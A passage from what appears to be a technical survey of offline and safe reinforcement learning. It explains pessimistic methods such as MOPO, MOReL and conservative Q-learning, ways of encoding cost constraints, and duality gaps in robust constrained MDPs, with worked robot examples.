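A penalty based on the Wasserstein distance can be smaller, but Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because it requires only bounded rewards.

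### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) maximises the penalised return. Its guarantee follows from the lemma used in both directions. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the path of $\pi$ in the learned model. The learned and true returns differ by at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, so the bound underestimates the return of $\pi$ by at most twice that amount. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ therefore satisfies

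$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \sup_\pi\big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

One candidate for $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data. The model should be accurate for the states and actions that policy visits, so Yu and colleagues expect MOPO to perform at least about as well as that policy.

MOPO's implementation replaces $u$ with a spread predicted by neural networks. It trains several networks on the recordings, and each predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and reward. It then simulates short runs from recorded states, choosing a network at random for each transition, and reduces each simulated reward by $\lambda$ times the largest spread that any network predicts. A standard algorithm learns from the recorded and simulated steps together. The user sets $\lambda$ by hand, because the predicted spread is not a proven limit on the error.

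Yu and colleagues compared this penalty with no penalty and with two other penalties, one based on the disagreement between the networks' mean predictions and the other on the model's true error, which can be computed only with access to the simulator. Two tasks required behaviour that was missing from the data. In one, the data show a simulated "cheetah" running, but the new reward is for jumping. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the data only show it running straight ahead. The table gives average returns.

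| Penalty | Cheetah running | Cheetah jumping | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| true model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

The practical penalties made almost no difference to ordinary running, but jumping succeeded only with them. MOPO's return for jumping was more than twice the best recorded episode's return of 1,809. The ant still succeeded at an angle of 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90, where even the best recorded episodes performed poorly.

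The penalty can also hurt performance. On a dataset that combines data from a fully trained hopping robot and a weaker one, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where 100 is expert level. The unpenalised method it builds on scored 56.0, and plain imitation of the data scored 111.9. If the model error was small along the path of the policy that produced the data, a penalty based on a true bound on that error would have kept MOPO from performing far worse than that policy, but the predicted spread that MOPO used gave no such guarantee.

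### MOReL: ending the run where the model is unknown

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a threshold instead of a graded penalty. They call a state-action pair known if the designer can guarantee that the model's total-variation error there is at most $\alpha$, and unknown otherwise. In the planning model, known pairs keep their reward and learned transitions. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a low reward at every step. Reaching an unknown pair therefore lowers a policy's estimated return, whatever the learned model predicts there.

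If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, HALT gives a reward of $-R$ and the starting distribution is known, the return in this pessimistic model exceeds the true return by at most $2\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. The designer has to subtract this amount to get a strict lower bound. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the amount is 198, while returns can span only 200, so the bound from a sharp cutoff is loose, like the one from a fixed penalty.

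The caution causes a second loss, which depends on $T$, the time at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. This loss is at most $\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\gamma^T]$. With the same $R$ and $\gamma$, this bound is about 181 when $T=10$, 27 when $T=200$, and 1.3 when $T=500$. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the data contain nothing about where the best policy goes, and every offline algorithm loses almost as much.

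The practical version trains four networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Planning without this safeguard often worked at first, but performance collapsed after a few hundred updates as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. With the safeguard, the return in the pessimistic model tracked the real return during training and never exceeded it by much.

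MOPO allows a policy to take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states, since each uncertain step only reduces the reward, whereas MOReL ends the run at the first unknown step. The original theory of both methods assumes the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves guarantees for a variant of MOReL that also learns the rewards.

### Pessimistic value iteration

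MOPO and MOReL change the model and then hand it to a planner. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put the penalty inside the planning step instead. Take a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At step $h$ it uses the data to estimate the expected reward plus the value of the next state, and subtracts a confidence width $\Gamma_h$:

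$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The algorithm clips the result to the range of possible returns, picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and records that maximum as $\hat V_h(s)$. The widths are valid if, with high probability, the estimate before subtraction is within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of the truth for every state, action and step. With finitely many states and actions, the widths shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to the state-action pair.

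If the widths are valid, each one covers the largest possible overestimate, so $\hat Q_h$ can never exceed the true expectation of the reward plus $\hat V_{h+1}$. Applying this from the last step to the first shows that $\hat V_1$ is a lower bound on the true expected return of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$.

Now follow any comparison policy $\pi$ through the real environment. The estimate can be too low by $\Gamma_h$ and the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma_h$, so $\hat Q_h$ is at most $2\Gamma_h$ below the truth. $\hat V_h$ is the maximum over actions, and so at least the $\hat Q_h$ of the action that $\pi$ takes. The recorded values therefore fall behind the true value of $\pi$ by at most $2\Gamma_h$ per step, and

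$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)-\hat V_1(s_1)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is only over the paths that $\pi$ takes. If the widths along its path are 0.05 at each of ten steps, $\hat\pi$ loses at most 1 relative to $\pi$, out of a possible 10. This bound stays the same even if ten thousand state-action pairs off the path have widths of 5. Without the penalty, a planner's loss also includes the overestimates along the path it chose, and it tends to choose paths where these are large. The bound also explains how the method can beat the people or policies that produced the data. Thousands of bad choices in the data do no harm if the good choices also appear often enough.

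Like the radius of an uncertainty set, the widths must allow for the algorithm computing $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same recordings. Jin and colleagues suggest either making the widths large enough to cover every value function the algorithm might produce, or splitting the recorded runs into $H$ parts and using a different part for each step. When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, splitting reduces the multiplier in the width from order $dH$ to order $\sqrt d\,H$, but leaves each step with only $1/H$ of the data.

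They also prove that, for linear problems, no algorithm can improve on the summed uncertainty along the best policy's path by more than factors of the dimension and horizon. Later work narrowed the gap. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the main part of the width can depend on how much the next value varies instead of on the full horizon $H$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, model-based methods now reach the optimal sample complexity even when data are very scarce. It is an open question whether model-free methods can do so in every regime while keeping their lower memory needs.

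The best-known method without a model is conservative Q-learning. It learns the value of each action, with an added training term that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, with a large enough weight on this term, the estimated value of a state, averaged over the policy's actions, is a lower bound on the true value. The estimates for individual actions may still be too high. A simpler version, which only lowers values, gives a lower bound for each action, but the bound is looser.

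### When a penalty equals a worst case

Every robust update is an ordinary update with a penalty. For an uncertainty set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ around the learned distribution and a value function $v$,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_p[v]=\mathbb E_{\hat P}[v]-\kappa(s,a),\qquad \kappa(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat P}[v]-\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_p[v]$$

If the planner recomputes $\kappa$ whenever $v$ changes, the penalised method and the robust one are identical. For a total-variation ball of radius $u$, $\kappa$ is at most $u$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values. MOPO's theoretical penalty uses the largest possible difference instead, so it is never smaller than $\kappa$ and gives a valid but looser bound, as in the moving robot example.

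*Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the identity but starts from the uncertainty set. It treats offline learning as a robust MDP, which makes its estimates pessimistic without a separately designed penalty.

A variance penalty can approximate the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler ball. Expanding the dual formula for that worst case in powers of $1/\beta$ and keeping only the first two terms gives the mean minus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ball's radius. For the delivery robot with next-state values of 10, 6 and 0, the variance is 9.96, and a radius of 0.02 gives 7.57. This is close to the exact worst case of 7.54 but slightly above it, so the approximation is not a guaranteed lower bound.

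*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) derives a similar penalty from a robust MDP, though it later drops such penalties. The derivation replaces the limit on the model's divergence with a penalty on that divergence, and ignores higher-order terms. The paper points out that the variance in the formula measures randomness in the environment, whereas the variance used in practice, taken across a set of learned networks, also includes uncertainty about the model.

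Suppose a robot skids on 10% of its attempts on a wet floor, and the designer knows that figure exactly. The expected return then needs no correction, but MOPO still penalises the wet floor because its predicted spread is large there. Too small a penalty is more dangerous, and this happens when the penalty is based on disagreement between networks that agree on a wrong prediction. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that poor uncertainty estimates often degrade both performance and generalisation.

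Pessimistic value iteration has the same difficulty with neural networks, since valid widths are hard to obtain outside linear problems. A common substitute computes the width by treating the network's last layer as fixed linear features, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee.

### Results on offline benchmarks

In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues compared methods on twelve D4RL datasets for three simulated robots that run, hop and walk. MOReL had an average score of 64.4, conservative Q-learning 54.9 and MOPO 36.6. They took the last two figures from those methods' own papers. MOReL scored highest on five of the datasets, so the ranking depended heavily on the data.

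By 2026, MOPO had become a baseline for newer methods. Lin and colleagues, whose method uses the worst case across several learned models at each update, report the highest average score on D4RL among the methods they compared. They also report consistently strong results on data from partly trained policies, whether alone or mixed with expert data. They took most of the other methods' scores from the original papers, so small differences may reflect tuning.

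In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas from 2020. They cut off simulated runs when every sampled next state is implausible under the model, as MOReL does, and penalise the remaining steps, as MOPO does. Their penalty measures how much the value of the next state varies across the models, whereas MOPO's measures the spread in the predicted state. This is closer to the simulation lemma, in which a prediction error matters only if it changes the value. They report higher returns than earlier methods on standard control tasks, particularly where the dynamics are irregular or the data sparse.

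D4RL is also easier to learn from than many real datasets. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) adds tests on NeoRL, a benchmark whose recordings come from more cautious policies, with as few as 100 runs per task. Most operators of real machines would record cautious policies, which leave large parts of the state space unvisited.

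## How can a hard constraint be written into the objective?

Maximising a lower bound on return does not keep an agent within a safety budget, so the optimisation must also include the budget. Most methods include it through a surrogate objective, which a standard planner can maximise instead of solving the constrained problem. To judge these methods separately from model uncertainty, we assume for now that we know the transition model exactly.

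### Fixed penalties

The simplest encoding subtracts a fixed amount $K$ from the return for every violation. Take again the robot that can use a bridge, worth 10 or 0 if it falls, or a road worth 6. If the fall probability is $p$, the bridge is worth $10(1-p)-Kp$, so the robot prefers the road only if

$$K>\frac{4}{p}-10$$

This threshold is 390 when $p=0.01$ and 3,990 when $p=0.001$. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot therefore avoids the first bridge but crosses the second. A finite penalty sets how heavily a fall counts against deliveries, but it does not forbid falls.

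The designer can choose $K$ to match a limit on the fall probability, but the right value depends on the rewards. With $K=70$, the robot refuses exactly the bridges whose fall probability exceeds 0.05. If the reward for crossing rises from 10 to 20 and $K$ stays the same, the robot will accept fall probabilities of up to 0.156.

Suitable penalty weights also differ between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

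A penalty is exact if maximising the penalised return gives a policy that solves the constrained problem. Suppose a robot must never fall, and a penalty $K$ is subtracted from the return if it does. Suppose also that some policy never falls and every other policy falls with probability at least $p_{\min}$. If returns before the penalty differ by at most $R$, a risky policy gains at most $R$ over a safe one and loses at least $Kp_{\min}$ in expected penalty, so any $K$ above $R/p_{\min}$ makes the penalty exact. Such a $p_{\min}$ may not exist if the robot can pass a cliff edge at any distance, since the probability of falling can then be arbitrarily small.

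Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive an exact penalty for planning with a model. They make unsafe states absorbing, or inescapable like MOReL's HALT state, with a reward of $-K$ at every step. The designer lists only the unsafe states. Other states may be irrecoverable, like that of a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The derivation assumes that actions have certain outcomes and that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within $H$ steps. An unsafe action can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps, followed by $-K$ forever, while a safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is always better if

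$$K>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough when $H=10$, because the agent also loses all its future rewards. When $H=500$, the penalty must exceed 151, because discounting reduces the weight of a disaster that far in the future.

The result is weaker when outcomes are random. In an extension that Thomas and colleagues sketch, an action is safe if the agent can keep the probability of ever failing below $p$ after taking it. Every other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The condition on $K$ then has a solution only if $q\gamma^H>p$, which requires a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. If some action has a risk of exactly $p$, then $q$ can't exceed $p$, and no penalty satisfies the condition.

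Their practical algorithm simulates ten steps ahead with several learned models. On four simulated robots, it earned similar or better returns than model-free safe methods, with far fewer violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. *ROSARL* (2023) also avoids setting the penalty by hand, by estimating it during training.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the budget. Maximising $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le d$ is equivalent to

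$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

The inner minimum is $J(\pi)$ if the policy is within the budget. Otherwise it is minus infinity, because $\lambda$ can grow without limit.

Algorithms usually solve the problem in the opposite order. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, finding the best policy is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of a step. The maximum of the objective is never below the constrained optimum, because the multiplier term is nonnegative for every feasible policy. The algorithm then searches for the $\lambda$ that minimises this maximum. Any difference between the minimum and the constrained optimum is the duality gap.

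Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that there is no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy costs strictly less than the budget. The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

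The return is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the cost has the same form with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $\rho_\pi$. The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose return and cost lie halfway between theirs. The best achievable return, plotted against the budget, is therefore a concave curve. A straight line can touch such a curve at $d$ and stay above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is the price $\lambda^*$ that closes the gap. (The gap can reopen when the model is uncertain, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows by example.)

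Suppose the bridge has a fall probability of 0.1 and the limit is 0.05. Always crossing is worth 9, but the best feasible policy crosses half the time and is worth 7.5. With a penalty of $\lambda=30$ per fall, the bridge is worth $9-0.1\times30=6$, the same as the road. Adding back $30\times0.05$ gives 7.5, which matches the best feasible policy, so the duality gap is zero.

At that penalty, however, all policies are equally good, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often the robot should cross. At any lower penalty the robot always crosses and breaks the limit, and at any higher penalty it never crosses. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region. Every fixed weighting of the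 rewards either leads to a policy that breaks a constraint or makes all policies equally good.

The multiplier also gives another exact penalty, $w\max(0,\,C(\pi)-d)$, which applies only to the excess over the budget. If $w>\lambda^*$, every policy that breaks the budget scores below the constrained optimum, because a weight of $\lambda^*$ is already enough to bring its score down to the optimum or lower. In the example, any $w$ above 30 works, and the best policy crosses exactly half the time. A standard planner can't maximise this objective directly, because the penalty depends on an average over whole episodes and not on individual steps.

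### Why costs oscillate during training

The usual update raises the multiplier when the cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why this makes costs overshoot. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost gets back to it. The multiplier is then too high, and the cost drops well below the limit before the multiplier comes back down. In one of the paper's robot tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart.

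Their remedy makes the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, which damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more general controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

Slow learning makes the overshoot worse. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated the policy gradually, it switched behaviour about 8,000 runs after the multiplier passed the critical value, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

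Because of the ties, older convergence proofs apply to a mixture policy, which picks at random from all the policies produced in training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires storing every policy and satisfies the constraint only on average across them, so the policy picked may break it badly.

They add a small bonus for randomness, which leaves a single best policy for each penalty. In the bridge example, the probability of crossing then falls smoothly as the penalty rises, and is one half at exactly 30. Their fastest algorithm without an inner loop needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ updates, ignoring logarithms, to reduce the final policy's error to $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The guarantee covers the final policy but not the policies used during training.

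Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the current multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. The agent then switches between policies, and its long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1.

### Log barriers

A log barrier rewards the policy for keeping a margin below the budget:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-C(\pi)\big)$$

The barrier term $\eta\log(d-C(\pi))$ falls to minus infinity as the cost $C(\pi)$ approaches the limit $d$. The gradient of the objective is $\nabla J-\frac{\eta}{d-C(\pi)}\nabla C$, so the barrier acts like a multiplier of $\eta/(d-C(\pi))$ on the cost, which rises as the margin $d-C(\pi)$ shrinks.

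Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) show in *IPO* that with $m$ constraints, the margin lowers the return by at most $m\eta$. For the bridge with a fall probability of 0.1, setting $\eta=0.3$ makes the robot cross 40% of the time, for a return of 7.2, exactly 0.3 less than without the margin. They assume in their proof that any point where the gradient is zero is optimal. This is correct for occupancy measures, but a neural network can get stuck at a worse point.

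The barrier is undefined at or above the budget, so training must start from a policy strictly within it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the logarithm with a straight line near and beyond the boundary, which allows training to start from any policy. With this change, the barrier is again only a finite penalty beyond the boundary, growing at a fixed rate with the size of the violation.

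A large update can jump over the barrier even from a feasible start. Reducing $\eta$ brings the solution closer to the constrained optimum but makes gradients near the boundary steeper, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, so updates must be smaller. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that with suitable step sizes and enough sampled episodes, every policy used in training stays within the budget with high probability. Their method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ samples, while a comparable method that only keeps the average over all training policies within the budget needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping every training policy within the budget takes 100 times as many samples.

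This protection applies to each policy's expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the barrier to problems where the only signal is binary feedback from people. The algorithm has to estimate both the margins and a safe step size from that feedback.

### Lyapunov functions

A budget on the expected cost of a whole episode is awkward for a planner that chooses one action at a time. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test at each state. They use a Lyapunov function $L(s)\ge0$, which we can read as the cost allowance left in state $s$. It is zero at the end of the episode and at most $d$ in the starting state $s_0$. A policy passes the test in state $s$ if

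$$c(s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\ \le\ L(s)$$

At each state, the immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. If a policy meets this condition at every state, applying it at the start gives $L(s_0)\ge\mathbb E[c(s_0)+L(s_1)]$. Applying it again at $s_1$ gives $L(s_0)\ge\mathbb E[c(s_0)+c(s_1)+L(s_2)]$, and so on to the end of the episode, where the allowance is zero. The expected total cost is therefore at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d$. The planner can then maximise return by ordinary dynamic programming, using only policies that meet the condition at every state.

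The designer builds $L$ from a baseline policy that meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the baseline has an expected cost of 2 over an average of 30 steps. Spreading the unused 3 evenly over those steps gives 0.1 per step. If $L(s)$ is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step, a new policy passes the test only if its expected next allowance exceeds the baseline's by at most 0.1.

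Chow and colleagues also consider choosing the extra allowances with a linear programme that maximises their sum over all states. The solution puts the whole surplus on the state that the baseline visits least, because allowance there uses the least budget. This leaves no slack in the other states, so the even split will often be more useful.

If $L$ and the transition model are exact, every policy that passes the test is feasible, including those in the middle of training, but the best feasible policy may fail. Chow and colleagues prove that the best feasible policy passes if the baseline is close enough to it, but the designer can rarely check this without already knowing the best policy.

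### Limits at every step

Except for penalties on single states, these encodings limit an expected total. If no step may exceed a limit, the planner can remove dangerous actions before it optimises. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) defines an action as unsafe if any possible next state would break the limit, and a state as unsafe if it has no safe action. Because an action that is harmless now may still lead to a state with no safe action, the planner works backwards from the last step and keeps only actions that always lead to a state with a safe action. It then maximises return over the remaining actions, and no step can break the limit.

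This encoding depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A one-in-a-billion chance of a fall rules out the bridge, just as a one-in-ten chance would. If the road carries such a chance too, no policy is allowed. Shi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the possible next states but not their probabilities. The agent can run into a real danger that is missing from its list of possible states, and it may never try the best action if the list includes a danger that doesn't exist. They also show that learning safely requires a known safe way to act in the first episode.

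Some methods approximate such limits with a separate multiplier for each state. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which plans motion for self-driving cars, the ideal multiplier is zero in safe states, finite on the boundary and infinite where the car can't stay within the limit. In practice, a threshold replaces the infinite value. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that its theory calls for a multiplier that depends on the state and action, but its experiments use a single number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints.

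### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The remaining option is to cap the total cost of every single episode. A policy that sees only the robot's position can't do this well, since the right action depends on how much budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $z_0=d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

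where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. While $z_t\ge0$ the agent receives its normal reward, and once $z_t<0$ it receives $-n$ at every step. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover.

If $n$ is infinite, any policy with a finite expected return stays within the budget with probability 1, and the best such policy solves the constrained problem. If every policy has some chance of overspending, the constrained problem has no solution. In practice, algorithms need a finite $n$, which again amounts to a fixed penalty. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those of the exact problem.

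Sootla and colleagues tested the method on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40. Two standard methods for average constraints met the limit on average, but they favoured reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so some episodes went well over. The agent had the best overall results when its state included the remaining budget. Removing the budget from the state while keeping the penalty led the policy to leave part of its budget unused and earn less. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 led to fewer bad episodes, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the limit.

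The method does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce these violations, and that tracking the budget often helps with average constraints too. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), McMahan and Zhu provide hardness results and approximation methods for constraints on the running total that must hold at every step with probability 1.

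### What each encoding protects

The table assumes a correct model and a successful optimisation.

| Encoding | What it limits | Protection during training | Protection after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | no set limit, unless the penalty is exact | no | only if the penalty is exact |
| Lagrange multiplier | average cost | no | yes, for a mixture of policies or with a bonus for randomness |
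| Log barrier | average cost | yes, with high probability, from a feasible start with small enough steps | yes |
| Lyapunov function | average cost | yes, given a feasible baseline and an exact $L$ | yes |
| Removing unsafe actions | every step | yes, given the possible next states and a safe start | yes |
| Remaining budget in the state | total cost of each episode | no | yes with an infinite penalty, approximately with a finite one |

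## Why is it hard to earn reward and keep constraints in the worst case?

The robust Bellman equation handles an uncertain model without budgets, and the encodings above handle budgets with a known model. A robust constrained MDP combines the two. It judges the return and each cost by its own worst case over the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C_i(\pi,P)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

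If the set contains the true model, a feasible policy keeps all $m$ budgets on average and earns at least its worst-case return.

For a rectangular set, checking a given policy is easy. One run of the robust Bellman recursion with the policy fixed gives its worst-case return, and one more run per budget gives each worst-case cost. Finding a good policy is much harder, because the worst model for the return may differ from the worst model for a cost.

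### Two worst cases that never occur together

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, contains a two-state example, which we can picture as a robot that is either at work or in a service bay. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and each step in the bay adds 1 to a service total. At work, the robot can carry on or try to enter the bay. If it tries, it stays at work with probability $p$ and enters the bay otherwise. After one step in the bay, it returns to work.

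The designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Let $\gamma=0.5$, and suppose that the expected discounted service must be at least 0.1. (A required minimum is a budget with the sign reversed, so its worst case is the lowest value.) If the robot asks for the bay with probability $x$ at each step at work, its return and service are

$$J=\frac{4}{2+x(1-p)},\qquad S=\frac{2x(1-p)}{2+x(1-p)}$$

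The return is lowest when the bay is easy to enter ($p=0.25$), because the robot then spends more time away from work. The service is lowest when the bay is usually full ($p=0.75$). The worst cases are therefore

$$J_{\min}(x)=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad S_{\min}(x)=\frac{2x}{8+x}$$

The service requirement holds if $x$ is at least $8/19$, or about 0.42. Asking more often lowers the return, so the best policy uses this probability and has a worst-case return of $19/11\approx1.727$.

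No single model produces both of these worst cases. Every step adds 1 to either the return or the service, so the two always sum to 2. With $p=0.25$ the policy earns 1.727 and receives 0.273 of service, and with $p=0.75$ it earns 1.9 and receives 0.1. A designer who knew $p$ could earn 1.9 at either value.

A planner that takes the worst case of each total separately has the right objective but can't solve it with a single Bellman recursion. Merging the totals into one reward, with a weight $\lambda$ on service, would give an ordinary robust MDP, but it would overstate what a policy guarantees because the opponent would have to use the same model for both totals. With $\lambda=1$, for example, the merged reward is 1 at every step, so every policy has a worst case of 2 and the uncertainty appears to have no effect. Judged separately, the policy that always asks for the bay has worst cases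 of $16/11$ and $2/9$, which add up to only 1.68.

### The duality gap

With a known model, a designer can price a constraint with a multiplier and lose nothing. In the service example, the price $\lambda$ gives the problem

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{x}\ \big[J_{\min}(x)+\lambda\,(S_{\min}(x)-0.1)\big]$$

For any $\lambda$, the maximum is reached either by never asking for the bay, which scores $2-0.1\lambda$, or by always asking, which scores $16/11+(11/90)\lambda$. The larger of the two scores is lowest at $\lambda=27/11$, where both equal $193/110\approx1.755$. The constrained optimum is $19/11=190/110$, so the duality gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027.

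Missing the best policy matters more than the size of the gap. In the earlier bridge example, every policy tied at the critical price, including the best one. Here the best policy, $x=8/19$, scores 1.727 at the critical price, which is less than either extreme scores. A planner that adjusts the price and maximises exactly will therefore jump between never asking, which gives no service, and always asking, which guarantees a return of only 1.455. It will never settle on $x=8/19$.

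Ma and colleagues set the required service to 1, which no policy can meet, since even always asking guarantees only $2/9$. The gap of $21/22$ they report is therefore for a problem with no solution. Their formulas are correct, though, and a requirement of 0.1 gives a valid counterexample.

The cause shows up in the trade-off between the two totals. Eliminating $x$ gives the best worst-case return for a required service of $s$:

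$$J=\frac{3}{1+s}-1$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, $(0,\,2)$ and $(2/9,\,16/11)$. At $s=0.1$, for example, the curve is at 1.727 and the line at 1.755. Using a multiplier, we can find only the line. With a known model, the curve can't fall below the line because there is always a policy halfway between any two others, but the robust problem can lack such policies.

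### Choosing a policy by lot

The robot can recover the halfway policies by choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode. Suppose it chooses the policy that always asks for the bay with probability 0.45, and the policy that never asks with probability 0.55. Its worst-case service is $0.45\times2/9=0.1$, and its worst-case return is $0.55\times2+0.45\times16/11=193/110$. This return equals the multiplier's bound, so the gap is zero.

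If the robot knew $p$, it could match the lottery's averages by asking with a fixed probability $x$ at each step. It would need $x=0.421$ if $p=0.75$ but $x=0.373$ if $p=0.25$, so no single value of $x$ matches the lottery in both models.

The idea works beyond this example because, for any one model, a lottery's return is a weighted average of its policies' returns. The minimum of these averages over the models is a concave function of the odds, so the trade-off curve for lotteries is concave too. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and coauthors proved in 2024 that there is no duality gap when the agent draws a deterministic policy at the start of each round. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since the usual definition asks for one policy that may randomise at each step.

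A lottery also weakens the protection. The robot gets no service in 55% of episodes, and only the average over many draws meets the requirement. If the designer deploys the robot once and draws once, that average may offer little protection.

### Gradients that cancel

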